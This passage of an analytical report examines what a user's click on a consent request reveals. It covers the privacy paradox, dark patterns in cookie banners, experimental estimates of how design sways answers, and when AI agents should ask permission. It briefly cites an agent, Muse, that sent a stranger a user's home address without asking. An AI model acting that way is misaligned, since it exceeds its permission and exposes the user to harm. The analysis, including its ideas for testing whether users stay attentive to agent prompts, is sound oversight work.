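| Explanation | What a press of "Allow" reflects | What an assistant could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
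| Rational trade-off | The benefit was worth more to her than the data | Her price, which should hold for similar offers |
| Present bias | The benefit was immediate and the harm distant | Little about what she would choose in advance |
| Ignorance of consequences | What she believed would happen | Her preferences only if her beliefs were correct |
| Resignation | Refusing seemed pointless | That she expects refusal to fail |
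| Preferences made up on the spot | Partly the wording, order and starting point | Her answer to this request and not much more |

Critics of clicked consent often understate the case that people trade privacy rationally. In a German study by Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch, described by Kokolakis, people bought a DVD from one of two nearly identical shops. One shop asked for their income and full date of birth, and the other for their favourite colour and year of birth. When the first shop charged €1 less, almost everyone chose it. When the prices were the same, people used both shops equally often, even though they could have kept the more sensitive data private at no extra cost. Some may not have noticed the difference, but many presumably did not mind. The Pittsburgh result also supports the case for a rational trade-off, since nearly half of the shoppers who already had anonymity gave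 it up for $2. A system that treated all such choices as mistakes would be wrong about many of these people.

Present bias is the tendency to give too much weight to immediate effects. Suppose that sharing some data brings a user a benefit worth 2 now and a harm worth 3 next year, and that she counts anything in the future at half its value. She compares 2 with 1.5 and shares. If someone asks her today about an offer that will arrive next month, both the benefit and the harm are in the future, so she compares 1 with 1.5 and refuses. If she knows she behaves this way, she has a reason to lock in the refusal beforehand, just as dieters avoid keeping sweets in the house.

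Cofone used this idea to separate present bias from uncertainty. A person who is merely unsure about the consequences would prefer to keep her options open until she knows more. In the experiment, 357 Americans could have a $7 Starbucks voucher if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher if they did not. They could decide at once or wait a week for details of the website. Waiting cost one group $1, and deciding at once cost another group $1.

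When neither option cost extra, 22% of people waited. The share fell to 14% when waiting cost $1 and rose to 61% when deciding at once cost $1. Only 10% of people in the last group paid the dollar to lock in the private voucher. Cofone concludes that uncertainty explains the behaviour better than temptation does, so it is not a paradox.

The evidence for this conclusion is thin. In the direct comparison, 17 people paid to wait and 12 paid to lock in privacy, a difference that could easily be chance. The jump to 61% is much larger, but people in that group also got $1 more for waiting, so anyone who wanted a bigger voucher had a reason to wait. And because all the vouchers arrived on the same later date, the experiment offered little immediate temptation. An assistant can allow for both accounts, though, by letting users set refusals in advance and change their minds when they learn more.

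Ignorance is part of the explanation. Cofone cites a Pew survey in which 67% of American adults said they understood little or nothing about what companies do with their personal data. But giving people more information often has little or no effect. The Berlin shoppers revealed just as much after signing the harsher privacy statement, and extra details about the wallets' privacy features had little effect on the MIT students' choices. Information seems to affect choices when it is short and lets people compare options as they decide. Kokolakis describes an experiment in which a search engine showed short summaries of shops' privacy practices, and shoppers bought from the more protective shops. In another, privacy-conscious smartphone users were willing to pay $1.50 more for a less intrusive app, but only if they saw the apps' permissions side by side.

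Svirsky's experiment in *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?* (2018) shows the limits of the two most common explanations of privacy behaviour, which are that people's choices reveal what they want and that people don't understand what they are choosing. An assistant therefore can't assume that a click made after a clear notice shows what the user wants.

People who are resigned know that they are giving something up but no longer think that refusing helps. This can be reasonable. If 50 companies already have a woman's address, refusing the 51st removes very little of the risk, even if she would pay $100 to have all of them delete it. She may care a lot about privacy and still accept the request because one more refusal is worth little to her. A system that learns from clicks could easily mistake her resignation for indifference. As she accepts more requests, the system shares more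 of her data, which gives her more reason to give up. One way to check is to offer her a single control that covers everything, such as a setting that stops all the companies from using her address. Someone who accepts every request but uses that setting was probably resigned, not indifferent.

If people make up their preferences on the spot, they may have no stable preference for the assistant to find. The gift card experiment is the best evidence for this, because the cards, the money and the recipient of the data were the same in every group. About six in ten shoppers would apparently have chosen the same way from either starting position, so it would be too strong to say that people have no privacy preferences at all. But the assistant cannot tell from a single click whether its user's choice is that stable.

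### The argument that the paradox is a myth

Solove (2021), in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, argues that there is no paradox for these five explanations to explain. Surveys measure how much people care about privacy in general, while experiments record a decision about particular data, a particular recipient and a particular moment. Solove holds that such a decision reflects how much risk the person sees in that situation. Someone may give a shop her address for a dollar because she expects a few catalogues, but she would never give it to a stalker, so her choice at the shop does not show that she values privacy at a dollar.

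Solove applies this to the DVD experiment, whose researchers concluded that people were unwilling to pay for privacy. He replies that the experiment shows only that participants would not pay to avoid telling a shop their income, in a region where strict laws limit what shops can do with that information. He adds that few people want to hide everything about themselves, and that people usually want to share selectively without coming to harm.

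A study of social network profiles by Zeynep Tufekci fits his account. Many people listed their religion, political views and sexual orientation, which most classifications treat as sensitive. They were more careful with phone numbers and addresses, especially women. The odds of listing a phone number were three times as high for men as for women. People could probably imagine unwanted calls and visits more easily than harm from listing their beliefs, and women had more reason to worry about such calls and visits.

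Solove also distinguishes between wanting privacy for oneself and valuing the right to it. Someone who agrees to every request may still want to be able to refuse, and may want other people to have that choice. An assistant that stopped asking because she always says yes would take away her choice, and her record of clicks can't show whether she would mind losing it.

Solove's argument works well against the Berlin experiment, which compared broad concerns with answers about cameras and jackets. It works less well against the study by Norberg and her colleagues, who asked people about the same kind of information both times. Solove could reply that a hypothetical question and a real request are still different situations, and he does argue that people decide according to whatever is on their minds at the moment. But if every moment counts as a new situation, no behaviour could conflict with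 any attitude, and the claim that there is no paradox becomes almost impossible to test.

The gift card results are a further difficulty because differences in risk can't explain them. The risk was the same in every group, yet 52% of one group ended up with anonymous cards and only 10% of another. Solove accepts that framing, manipulation and effort distort behaviour, and he thinks the people who stress these distortions have won the argument against those who treat behaviour as the true measure of preferences. He doubts only that removing the distortions would solve the problem, because even a perfectly rational person could not keep up with thousands of organisations that combine and reuse her data.

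Solove's argument removes the apparent contradiction between what people do and what they say. This makes the click more sensible, but it also reduces what the click can show. On his account, a user who opened her inbox on Monday so that an assistant could find a hotel date made a decision about that risk at that time. The assistant can't infer that she would open it on Thursday for a dentist's appointment, because Solove warns against generalising even between nearly identical situations.

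Past choices can help to predict later ones, so that warning is too strict if it denies this. Someone who has refused location access to 40 apps will probably refuse the next one too. An assistant can reasonably use the pattern to decide which option to show her first, or whether a request is worth making. But the pattern doesn't justify skipping the request and assuming she agrees, because the assistant would not have her permission even if it predicted her answer correctly.

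### Privacy for its own sake and for its consequences

In *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* (2022), Tesary Lin explains why privacy preferences vary with context by splitting them into two parts. An intrinsic preference is a wish to keep something private even when nothing bad could follow, and an instrumental preference is a wish to avoid what someone might do with the information. The woman with letters from a clinic in her inbox may fear that an insurer would use them to charge her more. She may also dislike the idea of a stranger in a country she will never visit reading them. The fear depends on who reads the letters, but she could feel much the same dislike whoever it was.

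Some evidence suggests that both parts exist. Cofone chose harmless information for the voucher experiment so that people's choices would mainly reflect the intrinsic value of privacy. In the group where no option cost extra, a quarter immediately took the smaller voucher, giving up $2 to keep their name and favourite drink off a website. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* finds that people are reluctant to share data when they are thinking about its resale. It also finds that neither the number of parties with access nor any added risk explains this reluctance, so some people apparently object to the sale itself.

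The split would help an assistant if it could learn the two parts separately. Let *b* be the benefit a user gets from sharing, *i* the intrinsic cost and *r* the cost of the risk she sees in that situation. She agrees if

*b* > *i* + *r*.

Suppose Anna has *i* = 1 and *r* = 3, and Clara has *i* = 4 and *r* = 0. If both receive an offer with *b* = 5, both accept, so their clicks look the same. Now suppose a new law removes the risk, and another company makes an offer with *b* = 2. Anna accepts because her *i* + *r* has fallen to 1, but Clara refuses because hers is still 4. An assistant that inferred from the first offer that both women would share their data again would be wrong about Clara.

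In principle, Lin's distinction makes clicks more useful than they are on Solove's account. The intrinsic part might carry over from one setting to another, though the assistant would have to estimate the risk anew each time. But it could separate the two only by watching the same user make several choices that differed in risk and little else. Ordinary use rarely provides such a series, and an assistant that arranged one would be exposing people to risks to study them. It would be safer and much quicker to ask the user whether she minds anyone reading the letters, or only people who could use them against her.

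Even a good series of choices would partly reflect the effort of refusing, which can lead a user to accept what she would rather refuse. In a field experiment on online data sharing, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2026) found that this kind of friction outweighs users' preferences. To learn anything about *i* or *r* from a click, the assistant would have to know how much effort refusing took, which depends on how the request was designed.

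## Measuring how much of a click comes from the interface

The designer of a consent request decides how hard it is to refuse, for example by putting "Reject all" next to "Accept all" or on a second screen. Researchers have shown people different cookie banners at random and compared their answers, which lets them estimate how much the layout affects those answers.

### How a consent request can steer the answer

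A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people towards a choice that serves the designer. Five kinds are common in consent requests. The right-hand column gives an invented example of each for an assistant that requests access to a user's email.

| Kind | What the designer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | Makes one answer take more steps | "Allow" is on the first screen and "Don't allow" is behind "More options" |
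| Visual emphasis | Makes one answer stand out by colour, size or position | "Allow" is bright blue, with "Not now" in pale grey below it |
| Wording | Describes the answers in loaded or confusing language | The button for refusing reads "No, I'll waste time searching myself" |
| Pre-ticked box | Fills in an agreement that the user has to undo | A tick already stands next to "Use my messages to improve the assistant" |
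| Default | Decides what happens if the user doesn't answer | Closing the window leaves the access on |

*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) uses a different classification with three groups: obstruction, visual manipulation and persuasion. It counts acceptance by default as obstruction because the user has to act to avoid it.

Some people doubt that the label "dark pattern" is useful at all. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) reports that critics outside computer science have begun to dismiss the research as handwringing about sharp practices that are just as common offline. It also argues that the literature describes objectionable designs at length but rarely explains what makes them wrong.

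For someone interpreting a click, the size of the design's effect matters more than the designer's motives. Designs can also steer people towards privacy. Apple's prompt about tracking by apps lists refusal first and uses wording that discourages sharing, and only around 44% of people agree to be tracked. Agreeing to that prompt is better evidence of willingness to share than agreeing to a banner with no visible way to refuse.

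### How common the patterns are, and the ruling on pre-ticked boxes

Obstruction is the most common of these patterns on cookie banners. Farronato and colleagues put its share at 78.5%, citing a 2019 study by Utz and colleagues. The share may have fallen because regulators have acted since then. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has pursued Epic Games and Amazon over designs that led to accidental purchases or made subscriptions hard to cancel. California, Colorado and Connecticut have banned interfaces that manipulate people into sharing more data. However, Farronato and colleagues still describe a banner that hides "reject" as the most common design in the United States.

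European law is clearest about pre-ticked boxes. The ruling on them arose from a dispute between Germany's federation of consumer organisations and the company Planet49 (Etteldorf, *Court of Justice of the European Union*, 2019). Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether such a box could establish consent to cookies, and the CJEU ruled that it could not (*Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)*, 2019). Websites must also tell users how long the cookies will operate and whether third parties can access them (IPPT, *Pre-checked checkbox does not validly constitute consent for the use of cookies*, 2019).

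The ruling makes sense as a point about evidence, because a box could stay ticked either because the user agrees or because the user never noticed it. But Planet49 deals with only one row of the table. It does not settle how many screens may stand between a user and "reject", or what a website should conclude when someone closes the banner. National regulators disagree about the second question. Italy and Sweden interpret inaction as indecision, while France and Luxembourg interpret it as refusal, and neither interpretation makes it consent.

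### Six cookie banners and 563 people

Farronato and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Of the 1,227 who started, 563 ended up in the main sample, with an average age of 38. Each installed Cookie Manager, an extension for the Chrome browser, and cleared their existing cookies. When a participant visited a website for the first time, the extension showed its own banner in place of any the site had. Where technically possible, it passed the answer on to the site, so participants were making real choices about their data there.

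The extension randomly chose one of six banner designs for each person on each website, so the same person saw several designs. In the survey phase, participants visited 20 assigned websites, from Facebook and YouTube to a little-known weather site. In the organic phase, they browsed as usual for a week, and the extension showed banners less often.

The neutral banner listed cookie settings, "accept all" and "reject all" as three similar buttons. Two designs hid either "reject" or "accept" behind the settings button, and the others changed only the order or colour. Every banner also had an X to close it. The table shows the percentage of answers in each group. The remaining people accepted only some kinds of cookie. For the five other designs, each figure is the result for the neutral banner plus the estimated effect of the design.

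| Banner | Accept, survey | Reject, survey | Close, survey | Accept, organic | Reject, organic | Close, organic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 65 | 24 | 8 | 61 | 14 | 22 |
| "Accept" on top | 67 | 23 | 7 | 65 | 14 | 18 |
| "Accept" on top, other buttons grey | 69 | 22 | 7 | 64 | 12 | 20 |
| "Reject" on top | 65 | 25 | 7 | 61 | 16 | 20 |
| "Reject" hidden | 73 | 6 | 12 | 66 | 5 | 24 |
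| "Accept" hidden | 19 | 43 | 31 | 18 | 23 | 52 |

Hiding "reject" cut rejections by 17.8 percentage points in the survey phase, or about three quarters, and by 9.4 points in the organic phase. Fewer than half of the lost rejections in the survey phase, about 8 points, went to "accept all". Another 4 points went to closing the banner and nearly 6 to accepting only some cookies. Many people who wanted to refuse were apparently willing to look for another way to avoid accepting everything.

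The order and colour of the buttons had little effect. Putting "accept" on top raised acceptance by 3.8 points in the organic phase, and greying out the other buttons had no detectable further effect. This is probably because a grey button still takes only one click, while a hidden one takes several seconds longer to reach. Button colour seems to matter much less than whether both answers are on the first screen, which is useful to know when reviewing consent requests.

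Hiding "accept" had by far the largest effect, a drop of 46 points in the survey phase, partly because more people wanted that button. Farronato and colleagues suggest that the design may also have confused people, since websites never use it.

### Whether the neutral banner shows what people want

Acceptance did not collapse once refusing became easy. When asked why they had accepted, 38.6% of participants said they trusted the website, 21.9% said it was convenient, and 17.6% said it helped the site work. Fewer than 4% were unsure what cookies do. In a talk at an FTC conference in February 2026, Farronato and colleagues concluded that many consumers are happy to accept cookies.

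The economist Ginger Zhe Jin, who discussed the study at that conference, was less sure. In *Farronato, Fradkin and Lin “Designing Consent”*, Jin (2026) asks whether 61–65% is too high given the privacy concerns found in surveys, and whether people accept because they fear a site will work badly if they refuse. Her second question is more serious, because a fair layout would not correct a mistaken belief that a shop's basket will stop working without advertising cookies.

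Other studies of banners without nudges found acceptance between 77% and 83%, so 65% is not unusually high for this kind of question. But the sample is a reason for caution, because everyone in it had accepted $7.50 to install software that recorded their browsing, and someone who guards their privacy closely would probably have refused.

After allowing for the design, the researchers also found that differences between people's answers were more than five times as large as differences between websites. People were somewhat more likely to accept on sites they normally visited, and less likely on adult, political and government sites. An assistant that predicts a user's answer should therefore give more weight to the user's past answers than to the website. What people say about themselves helps only a little, since those who said they valued privacy highly were just 7 points more likely to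 reject.

### What people think the X does

During ordinary browsing, people closed the neutral banner nearly three times as often as they did on the assigned sites. In the final survey, 52.2% believed that closing a banner rejects cookies, although most American websites treat closing as acceptance. Another 21.7% believed that closing accepts cookies, and the rest were unsure.

If a website collects data from everyone who accepts or closes the banner, hiding "reject" benefits it more than the acceptance rate suggests. In the survey phase, the neutral banner would give such a site data from 73% of visitors, and the banner that hides "reject" would give it data from 85%. Some of the additional people clicked "accept", and others closed the banner, quite possibly thinking they had refused.

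Farronato and colleagues estimate that accepting by default is slightly better for the average user than rejecting by default, provided that the banner hides nothing. In their model, the average benefit is $2.65 a week when the default is to accept and $2.58 when it is to reject. But for the 18% of users who strongly dislike sharing, accepting by default lowers the weekly figure from $0.91 to −$0.12.

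Even if those estimates are right, a website doesn't get permission from any visitor by choosing a default that most visitors want. An assistant that treats a closed window as a yes doesn't get permission either. It also has a practical problem, because more than half of the people who close the window with the X may think they have said no.

### Finding preferences when choices depend on the design

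If 73% of people accept one banner and 19% accept another, neither figure alone can be the share who want cookies. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) develops a method for this kind of problem and introduces it with a privacy example. In the example, 40% of customers let an internet company use their data for advertising when they have to opt in to allow it, and 65% do when they have to opt out to refuse.

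The method focuses on people who choose against the default. 40% of customers share when the default is not to share, and 35% refuse when the default is to share. Goldin and Reck assume that these people would make the same choice under either default, so 75% of customers have stable choices and the other 25% follow the default. Of the stable group, 40 out of 75, or 53%, want to share.

In general, let *Y*₁ be the share who agree when the design favours agreeing, and *Y*₀ the share who agree when it favours refusing. The proportion of stable people who want to agree is

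*Y*₀ / (*Y*₀ + 1 − *Y*₁).

This works even if the researcher sees each person only once and can't tell who is stable, as long as the designs are randomly assigned.

In the survey phase of the cookie experiment, *Y*₁ = 0.733 with "reject" hidden and *Y*₀ = 0.186 with "accept" hidden. About 18.6% of people would accept under either design, 26.7% would accept under neither, and the other 54.7% choose differently depending on the design. Among people whose choice doesn't depend on the design, 0.186 / 0.453, or about 41%, accept. The same calculation for the organic phase gives 35%.

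Four assumptions support the result, and the cookie experiment satisfies some of them better than others.

- **The design does not change which outcome people prefer.** An extra click is a real cost and not only a way of presenting the choice, which makes this assumption delicate. Goldin and Reck allow such a cost to count as part of the frame if it doesn't affect which outcome a person would rather end up with. The 41% is therefore about having all the cookies or not, leaving aside the effort of choosing. It also means that people who move need not be confused. Someone may mildly prefer to reject cookies and sensibly decide that it isn't worth four more seconds.
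- **The design a person sees is unrelated to what they want.** The experiment meets this condition because the extension chose the banner at random.
- **People who choose the same way under both designs get what they prefer.** This fails if the same mistake affects them each time. Jin's worry about people who accept out of fear is a worry of this kind.
- **Nobody moves in the opposite direction from everyone else.** A suspicious user might refuse because the banner hides "reject", although she would have accepted from a site that made refusing easy. The method would mistake her for a stable person. Such mistakes pull the estimate towards 50%, so if there are many users like her, the true figure is below 41%.

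The method cannot determine the preferences of people whose choice changes with the interface, so it implies only that between 19% and 73% of the whole population want to accept. That range is too wide to be much use to a designer.

### Why the estimates of 41% and 63% disagree

Farronato and colleagues estimate from the same experiment that 63% of people in the survey phase intended to accept. They took the recorded answers at face value, except for people who closed the banner, whom they classified by what those people thought closing would do. The figure appears to average all six banners, including the one that hid "accept". A similar correction to the neutral banner alone would give about 67%.

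The two estimates describe different groups. The 41% covers only the 45% of people whose choices are stable, while the 63% covers everyone. Let *s* be the share of movers who would rather accept. The share of the whole population who would rather accept is then

0.186 + 0.547*s*,

which comes to 63% if *s* is about 81%. So the estimates are compatible if the people who follow the design are twice as likely to want cookies as the people who don't.

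The experiment gives some reason to believe such a large difference. Farronato and colleagues fitted a model with three types of user, measuring how much each type values accepting over rejecting and how much they dislike making an extra click. "Acceptors" (45% of users) value accepting at 2.66 units and dislike the extra click by 2.90. For "discerners" (37%), the figures are 1.21 and 1.66, and for "rejectors" (18%), they are −4.96 and 2.65. Apart from random variation in the model, only rejectors care enough about the choice to make the extra click. A method that learns from people who make that click will therefore give rejectors too much weight.

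Goldin and Reck expect this problem and show how much it can matter in a study of pension plans. At one American company, 49% of new employees joined the plan when they had to opt in, and 86% joined when they had to opt out. About 78% of the stable employees, those who would make the same choice under either default, wanted to join. Among employees who followed the default, the estimated share who wanted to join was 71% assuming they resembled stable colleagues of the same age, pay, sex and race, but 56% assuming they followed the default because they had less at stake.

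How people who close the banner are counted also explains part of the disagreement. The 41% figure counts all of them as not accepting, and 31% of people closed the banner that hid "accept". If closers had the same beliefs as other participants, perhaps three in ten of them meant to accept. With that correction, *Y*₁ rises to 77% and *Y*₀ to 28%, and the share of stable people who want to accept rises from 41% to about 55%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what people think the X button does.

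The 63% figure is probably closer to what these people would choose if every banner were fair and they knew what closing it did. It assumes that people's answers to a banner reflect what they value, which Farronato and colleagues acknowledge may not hold when users don't understand the consequences. The 41% figure, or 55% with the correction, is more useful for a developer who wants to know what share of firm answers are acceptances.

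A developer who runs the request can also learn about the people whose choice depends on the default. Goldin and Reck suggest varying something that makes people less sensitive to the design without changing what they want, such as giving them more time or a simpler way to opt out. In an invented continuation of their privacy example, such a change raises sharing from 40% to 45% under opt-in and lowers it from 65% to 50% under opt-out. The group that chooses the same way under both defaults grows from 75% of customers to 95%. The customers who joined this group make up 20% of all customers, and those among them who share make up 5%. So 25% of the new members want to share, compared with 53% of the original members. The company would have been wrong to assume that the two groups were alike.

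### What an assistant may infer from one click

An assistant usually has one user's answer to one design. If its developer knows how people in general respond to that design, the assistant can work out how much the answer reveals. The table shows this calculation for the survey phase, using the uncorrected figures and Goldin and Reck's assumptions.

| Banner | The user's answer | People who gave the same answer |
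|---|---|---|
| "Reject" hidden | Accepts | 25% would also accept with "accept" hidden, and 75% move with the design |
| "Reject" hidden | Does not accept | All would also decline with "accept" hidden |
| "Accept" hidden | Accepts | All would also accept with "reject" hidden |
| "Accept" hidden | Does not accept | 33% would also decline with "reject" hidden, and 67% move with the design |

As in the gift card experiment, answers that go against the design are more informative. If someone finds a hidden button to refuse, an assistant has little excuse for asking again in the hope that they will accept. Acceptances on the most common kind of American banner go along with the design, so they are much weaker evidence of what the user wants.

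The 25% in the first row is a strict standard, however, because it counts people as willing to share only if they would go looking for the "accept" button, which few would do for something they mildly like. A fairer comparison is with the neutral banner, which 65% of people accepted. If hiding "reject" puts nobody off accepting, then 65 of every 73 people who accepted when it was hidden, or 89%, would have accepted the neutral banner too. On this measure, someone who treats the click as willingness to accept cookies will usually be right, even when the banner was manipulative.

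The result depends on how many people want what is being offered, as an experiment by Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz shows. Strahilevitz (2022) described it to California's privacy regulator in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. The researchers recruited samples of American adults that resembled the online population. After about ten minutes of questions, they offered the participants a paid service that would supposedly protect them against identity theft.

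In the group that could simply accept or decline, 11% accepted. In a second group, 26% accepted after seeing mild dark patterns, which marked acceptance as recommended and made declining take an extra step with loaded wording. A third group also saw aggressive patterns, including several screens of warnings that people could not skip immediately, and 42% accepted.

Most acceptances of the identity service came from the design, unlike acceptances of cookies in the other experiment. Even if everyone who would have accepted a plain offer also accepted under the patterns, they made up only about 44% of those who accepted under the mild patterns and about 27% under the aggressive ones. The design mattered less for cookies because most participants were willing to accept them anyway, while hardly anyone wanted the identity service.

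The aggressive patterns annoyed people, but the mild ones more than doubled the number of acceptances without a comparable backlash. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild patterns. A developer who waits for complaints could therefore miss that a request's design is producing most of its acceptances, and that it works best on people who may be least able to deal with the results.

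A developer can measure this directly for its assistant's own requests by showing a plain version to a random group of users. If 30% of them allow access to their whole inbox, compared with 60% of users who see the usual design, at most half of those who agreed to the usual design would also have agreed to the plain one. The assistant cannot tell whether a given user is among them, which is one more reason to ask again before it opens letters from that user's clinic.

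A better request would make some of these calculations unnecessary. On the neutral banner, only 3% of people accepted some cookies and not others, since doing so meant opening a page of categories. When "reject" was behind the settings button, more people had to open that page, and the share rose to about 9%. Across the experiment, 83% of those who accepted only some cookies allowed them for preferences and functions, and only 7% allowed them for advertising. People can apparently choose between categories, but few will search for the option to do so. In the inbox case, the assistant could put "Only this booking" and "Don't allow" next to "Whole inbox" on the first screen. A user who then chose the whole inbox would have turned down a narrower permission that was just as easy to give.

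## How often to ask before answers lose their meaning

A request with three clear buttons is better evidence of consent than one that hides "Don't allow", but an assistant that shows it 20 times a day risks consent fatigue, the loss of attention or care that critics attribute to frequent requests. The term covers three claims: that answering takes time, that people pay less attention the more requests they see, and that repetition changes their answers. A designer who believed only the first claim would ask less often to save users time, but could still trust their answers.

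### What answering costs

Reading every privacy policy would be the largest cost, at more than $780 billion by a 2008 estimate, but most people avoid this cost because they don't read the policies.

Farronato and colleagues ran an experiment that measured the time people actually spend on cookie banners. Participants spent an average of 7.34 seconds on the neutral banner during ordinary browsing. At the average American wage of $36 an hour, that time is worth about 7 cents. Participants visited an average of 53 websites a week. If every site showed a banner, answering would take about six and a half minutes a week, worth roughly $4. Opening the settings page adds four seconds each time.

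The weekly figure is probably too high for most people, because they return to many of the same sites, and a site that remembers their answer doesn't need to ask again. An hour of casual browsing may also be worth less than an hour's wage. But the calculation leaves out annoyance, which is harder to value in money. noyb's *Open Letter* (2026), from a coalition of privacy and consumer groups, puts the time Europeans spend on banners at hundreds of millions of hours a year. That is roughly an hour per person in a union of about 450 million.

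### Banners every ten minutes or every hour

The same experiment tested whether more frequent requests change people's answers. During the week of ordinary browsing, the extension waited at least 10 minutes between banners for one randomly chosen group and at least 60 minutes for the other. The 10-minute group saw banners on 53% of the websites they visited, and the 60-minute group on 30%. Their answers were almost the same. The 10-minute group accepted 0.9 percentage points more often, rejected 0.5 points less often and closed the banner 0.3 points less often, and all three differences could easily be due to chance.

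This is evidence against the idea that people quickly give in when websites keep asking, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for acceptance runs from about 6 points lower to 8 points higher, so the experiment could have missed an effect twice as large as that of putting "accept" on top. Each participant saw several banner designs but only one frequency, which makes the comparison of frequencies much less precise than the comparison of designs.

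Farronato and colleagues add that the difference between 30% and 53% may be too small to produce fatigue, and that comparing 30% with 100% would be a stronger test. Both groups had also just answered about 20 banners during the survey phase. If fatigue sets in that early, the experiment had no rested group for comparison.

The result is even weaker evidence about attention, because someone who has stopped reading may keep giving the answer she would have given anyway, leaving the totals unchanged. One pattern suggests that attention did fall: the share of banners people closed without choosing rose by about 2 percentage points with each further day of the study. When the researchers compared people's later answers with their own earlier ones, closing rose by 2.3 points and acceptance fell by 2 points for every ten further websites. They think participants were probably losing interest in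 the study. Ordinary users may similarly lose interest in banners, but this experiment can't show it.

Underlying preferences seem to have stayed the same, though people may have switched to the quickest way to dismiss the prompt. After adjustment for what people thought closing the prompt would do, 62% meant to accept during ordinary browsing and 63% in the survey phase, while 30% meant to reject in both. If a site treats closing the prompt as acceptance, that switch would still change whose data the site collects.

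Repeated requests can also change the outcome even if users stay equally attentive. Suppose a user always wants to refuse but presses the wrong button 5% of the time, and a website asks again after every refusal until she accepts. Within 20 requests, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that the site will have recorded a yes by mistake.

### Klonick's case against cookie banners

Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, argues in *Ban Cookie Banners* (2025) that cookie banners should be abolished. Users click automatically to reach the page they want, she says, and endless requests teach them to give up their rights by reflex. Banners also regulate the wrong thing, in her view, because advertisers now rely more on other methods, such as fingerprinting, which recognises a device by its characteristics. Yet governments can point to the banners as proof that they have protected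 privacy, and companies that have learned to comply have little reason to support anything better.

The cookie experiment fits only part of this. Answers to the same designs differed greatly from person to person, whereas if clicking were a pure reflex, they would depend mainly on the layout. Many clicks therefore still carry some information about the person. Her argument about fingerprinting would hold even if everyone read every banner.

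Klonick leaves the question of what would replace the banners for a later debate. If legislators dropped the consent requirement along with the banners, websites could keep tracking people without asking. If they kept the requirement, most tracking would have to stop because, as noyb points out, European law prohibits it by default. An AI agent that stopped showing permission prompts would likewise have to either act without asking or not act.

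### Permission prompts for AI agents

Meta's executives argued against asking users about every small action, partly because users would start approving requests by reflex. This worry is more plausible for agents than for cookie consent requests. An agent mostly asks to do things that serve a task its user has just given it, so the right answer is nearly always yes. A user who approves without reading is therefore rarely wrong, and gets no warning that she has stopped paying attention.

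This makes approval rates hard to interpret. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which its user would endorse 970 on reflection. A careful user approves 97% of them and stops 30 mistakes, while a careless user approves 100% and stops none, so nearly identical rates can hide a large difference in oversight. A lower rate would not be reassuring either, since it might only mean that the agent proposes worse actions.

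A more useful figure is the share of bad requests that people refuse. A developer could estimate it by occasionally showing volunteers a request that no attentive user would approve, such as access to their photos to find the date of a hotel booking. The developer would block the action whatever the volunteer answered. Response times also provide a clue and are easier to collect. If a user takes half a second to approve a prompt that takes five seconds to read, she has almost certainly not read it.

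### A rule for asking

Suppose an agent has a permission that arguably covers an action, but it isn't sure that the user would want it. Let *q* be the probability that acting is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *a* the share of such errors that asking would remove, and *c* the cost of asking. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *qL*. If it asks, the user pays *c* and still suffers the errors that asking doesn't remove, for a total of *c* + *q*(1 − *a*)*L*. Asking is better when

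*q* × *L* × *a* > *c*.

The table shows how likely a mistake must be before asking is worthwhile. It uses 7 cents for *c*, on the assumption that a prompt takes about as long to answer as a cookie banner.

| Loss from a mistake | Asking removes every error | Asking removes half | Asking removes one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 14% | 28% | Never worthwhile |
| $5 | 1.4% | 2.8% | 14% |
| $500 | 0.014% | 0.028% | 0.14% |

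Reading Robb's keyboard listing probably belongs in the top row, and giving a stranger his home address probably belongs in the bottom row. Even if Muse had estimated a 99% chance that he wouldn't mind, and even if he read only half of its prompts, it should have asked him before sending the address. The dollar figures are rough, but the threshold is so low that Muse should still have asked if the loss were $50.

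Inattention raises every threshold, so an agent with a careless user should ask less about small matters. When the possible loss is large, asking is still worthwhile but doesn't protect the user enough. If *q* is 5%, *L* is $500 and the user catches only one error in ten, asking costs 7 cents and reduces the expected loss only from $25 to $22.50. The agent therefore needs a second safeguard, such as a delay during which the user can cancel.

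Careless answers can also make asking worse than doing nothing. Suppose 10% of users would gain $2 each from letting an assistant read the letters from their clinic, and the other 90% would lose $50 each. If the assistant leaves the letters alone, the average loss is 20 cents. If all users answer attentively, asking reduces this to 7 cents, the cost of the question itself. But if 5% of those who object press "Allow" by reflex, the average loss from unwanted reading is 0.9 × 0.05 × $50, or $2.25. An assistant with no particular need for the letters should therefore not ask to read them.

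The 7 cents also excludes any effect of one prompt on the user's attention to others. Suppose an agent asks 20 other questions a day, each about an action with an expected loss of $1, and one more prompt lowers the share of errors the user catches by one percentage point. The extra prompt then costs another 20 cents, nearly three times as much as the time it takes. The size of this effect for agents is the important unknown. The cookie experiment found no clear effect of frequency on answers, but it didn't measure how many mistakes people caught. A developer could measure this by planting bad requests and varying how often the agent asks.

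An agent can use the rule to decide whether to check before it relies on a permission of unclear scope. If it has no permission at all, it can only ask or leave the action alone, even when the expected loss is small, because a person's right to be asked isn't something for the agent to weigh against other factors.

### One choice for every website

The same rule applies to the choice between asking once and asking each time, with *q* as the share of cases in which a general answer would be wrong. If a wrong answer about cookies costs 20 cents and people answer attentively, asking on every site is worthwhile only if the general answer would be wrong on more than 35% of sites.

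Farronato and colleagues used their model to estimate how much users benefit each week under different arrangements. Only the differences between the figures are meaningful. The right-hand column is for the 18% of users who strongly dislike sharing.

| Arrangement | Average user | Users who strongly dislike sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Usual American banner: "reject" hidden, closing accepts | $2.03 | −$2.63 |
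| European norm: neutral banner, closing rejects | $2.58 | $0.91 |
| Neutral banner, closing accepts, users know this | $2.89 | $0.60 |
| Every site accepts for everyone, no questions | $5.81 | $0.37 |
| Every site rejects for everyone, no questions | $4.98 | $5.03 |
| Each user chooses once in the browser | $6.63 | $5.03 |

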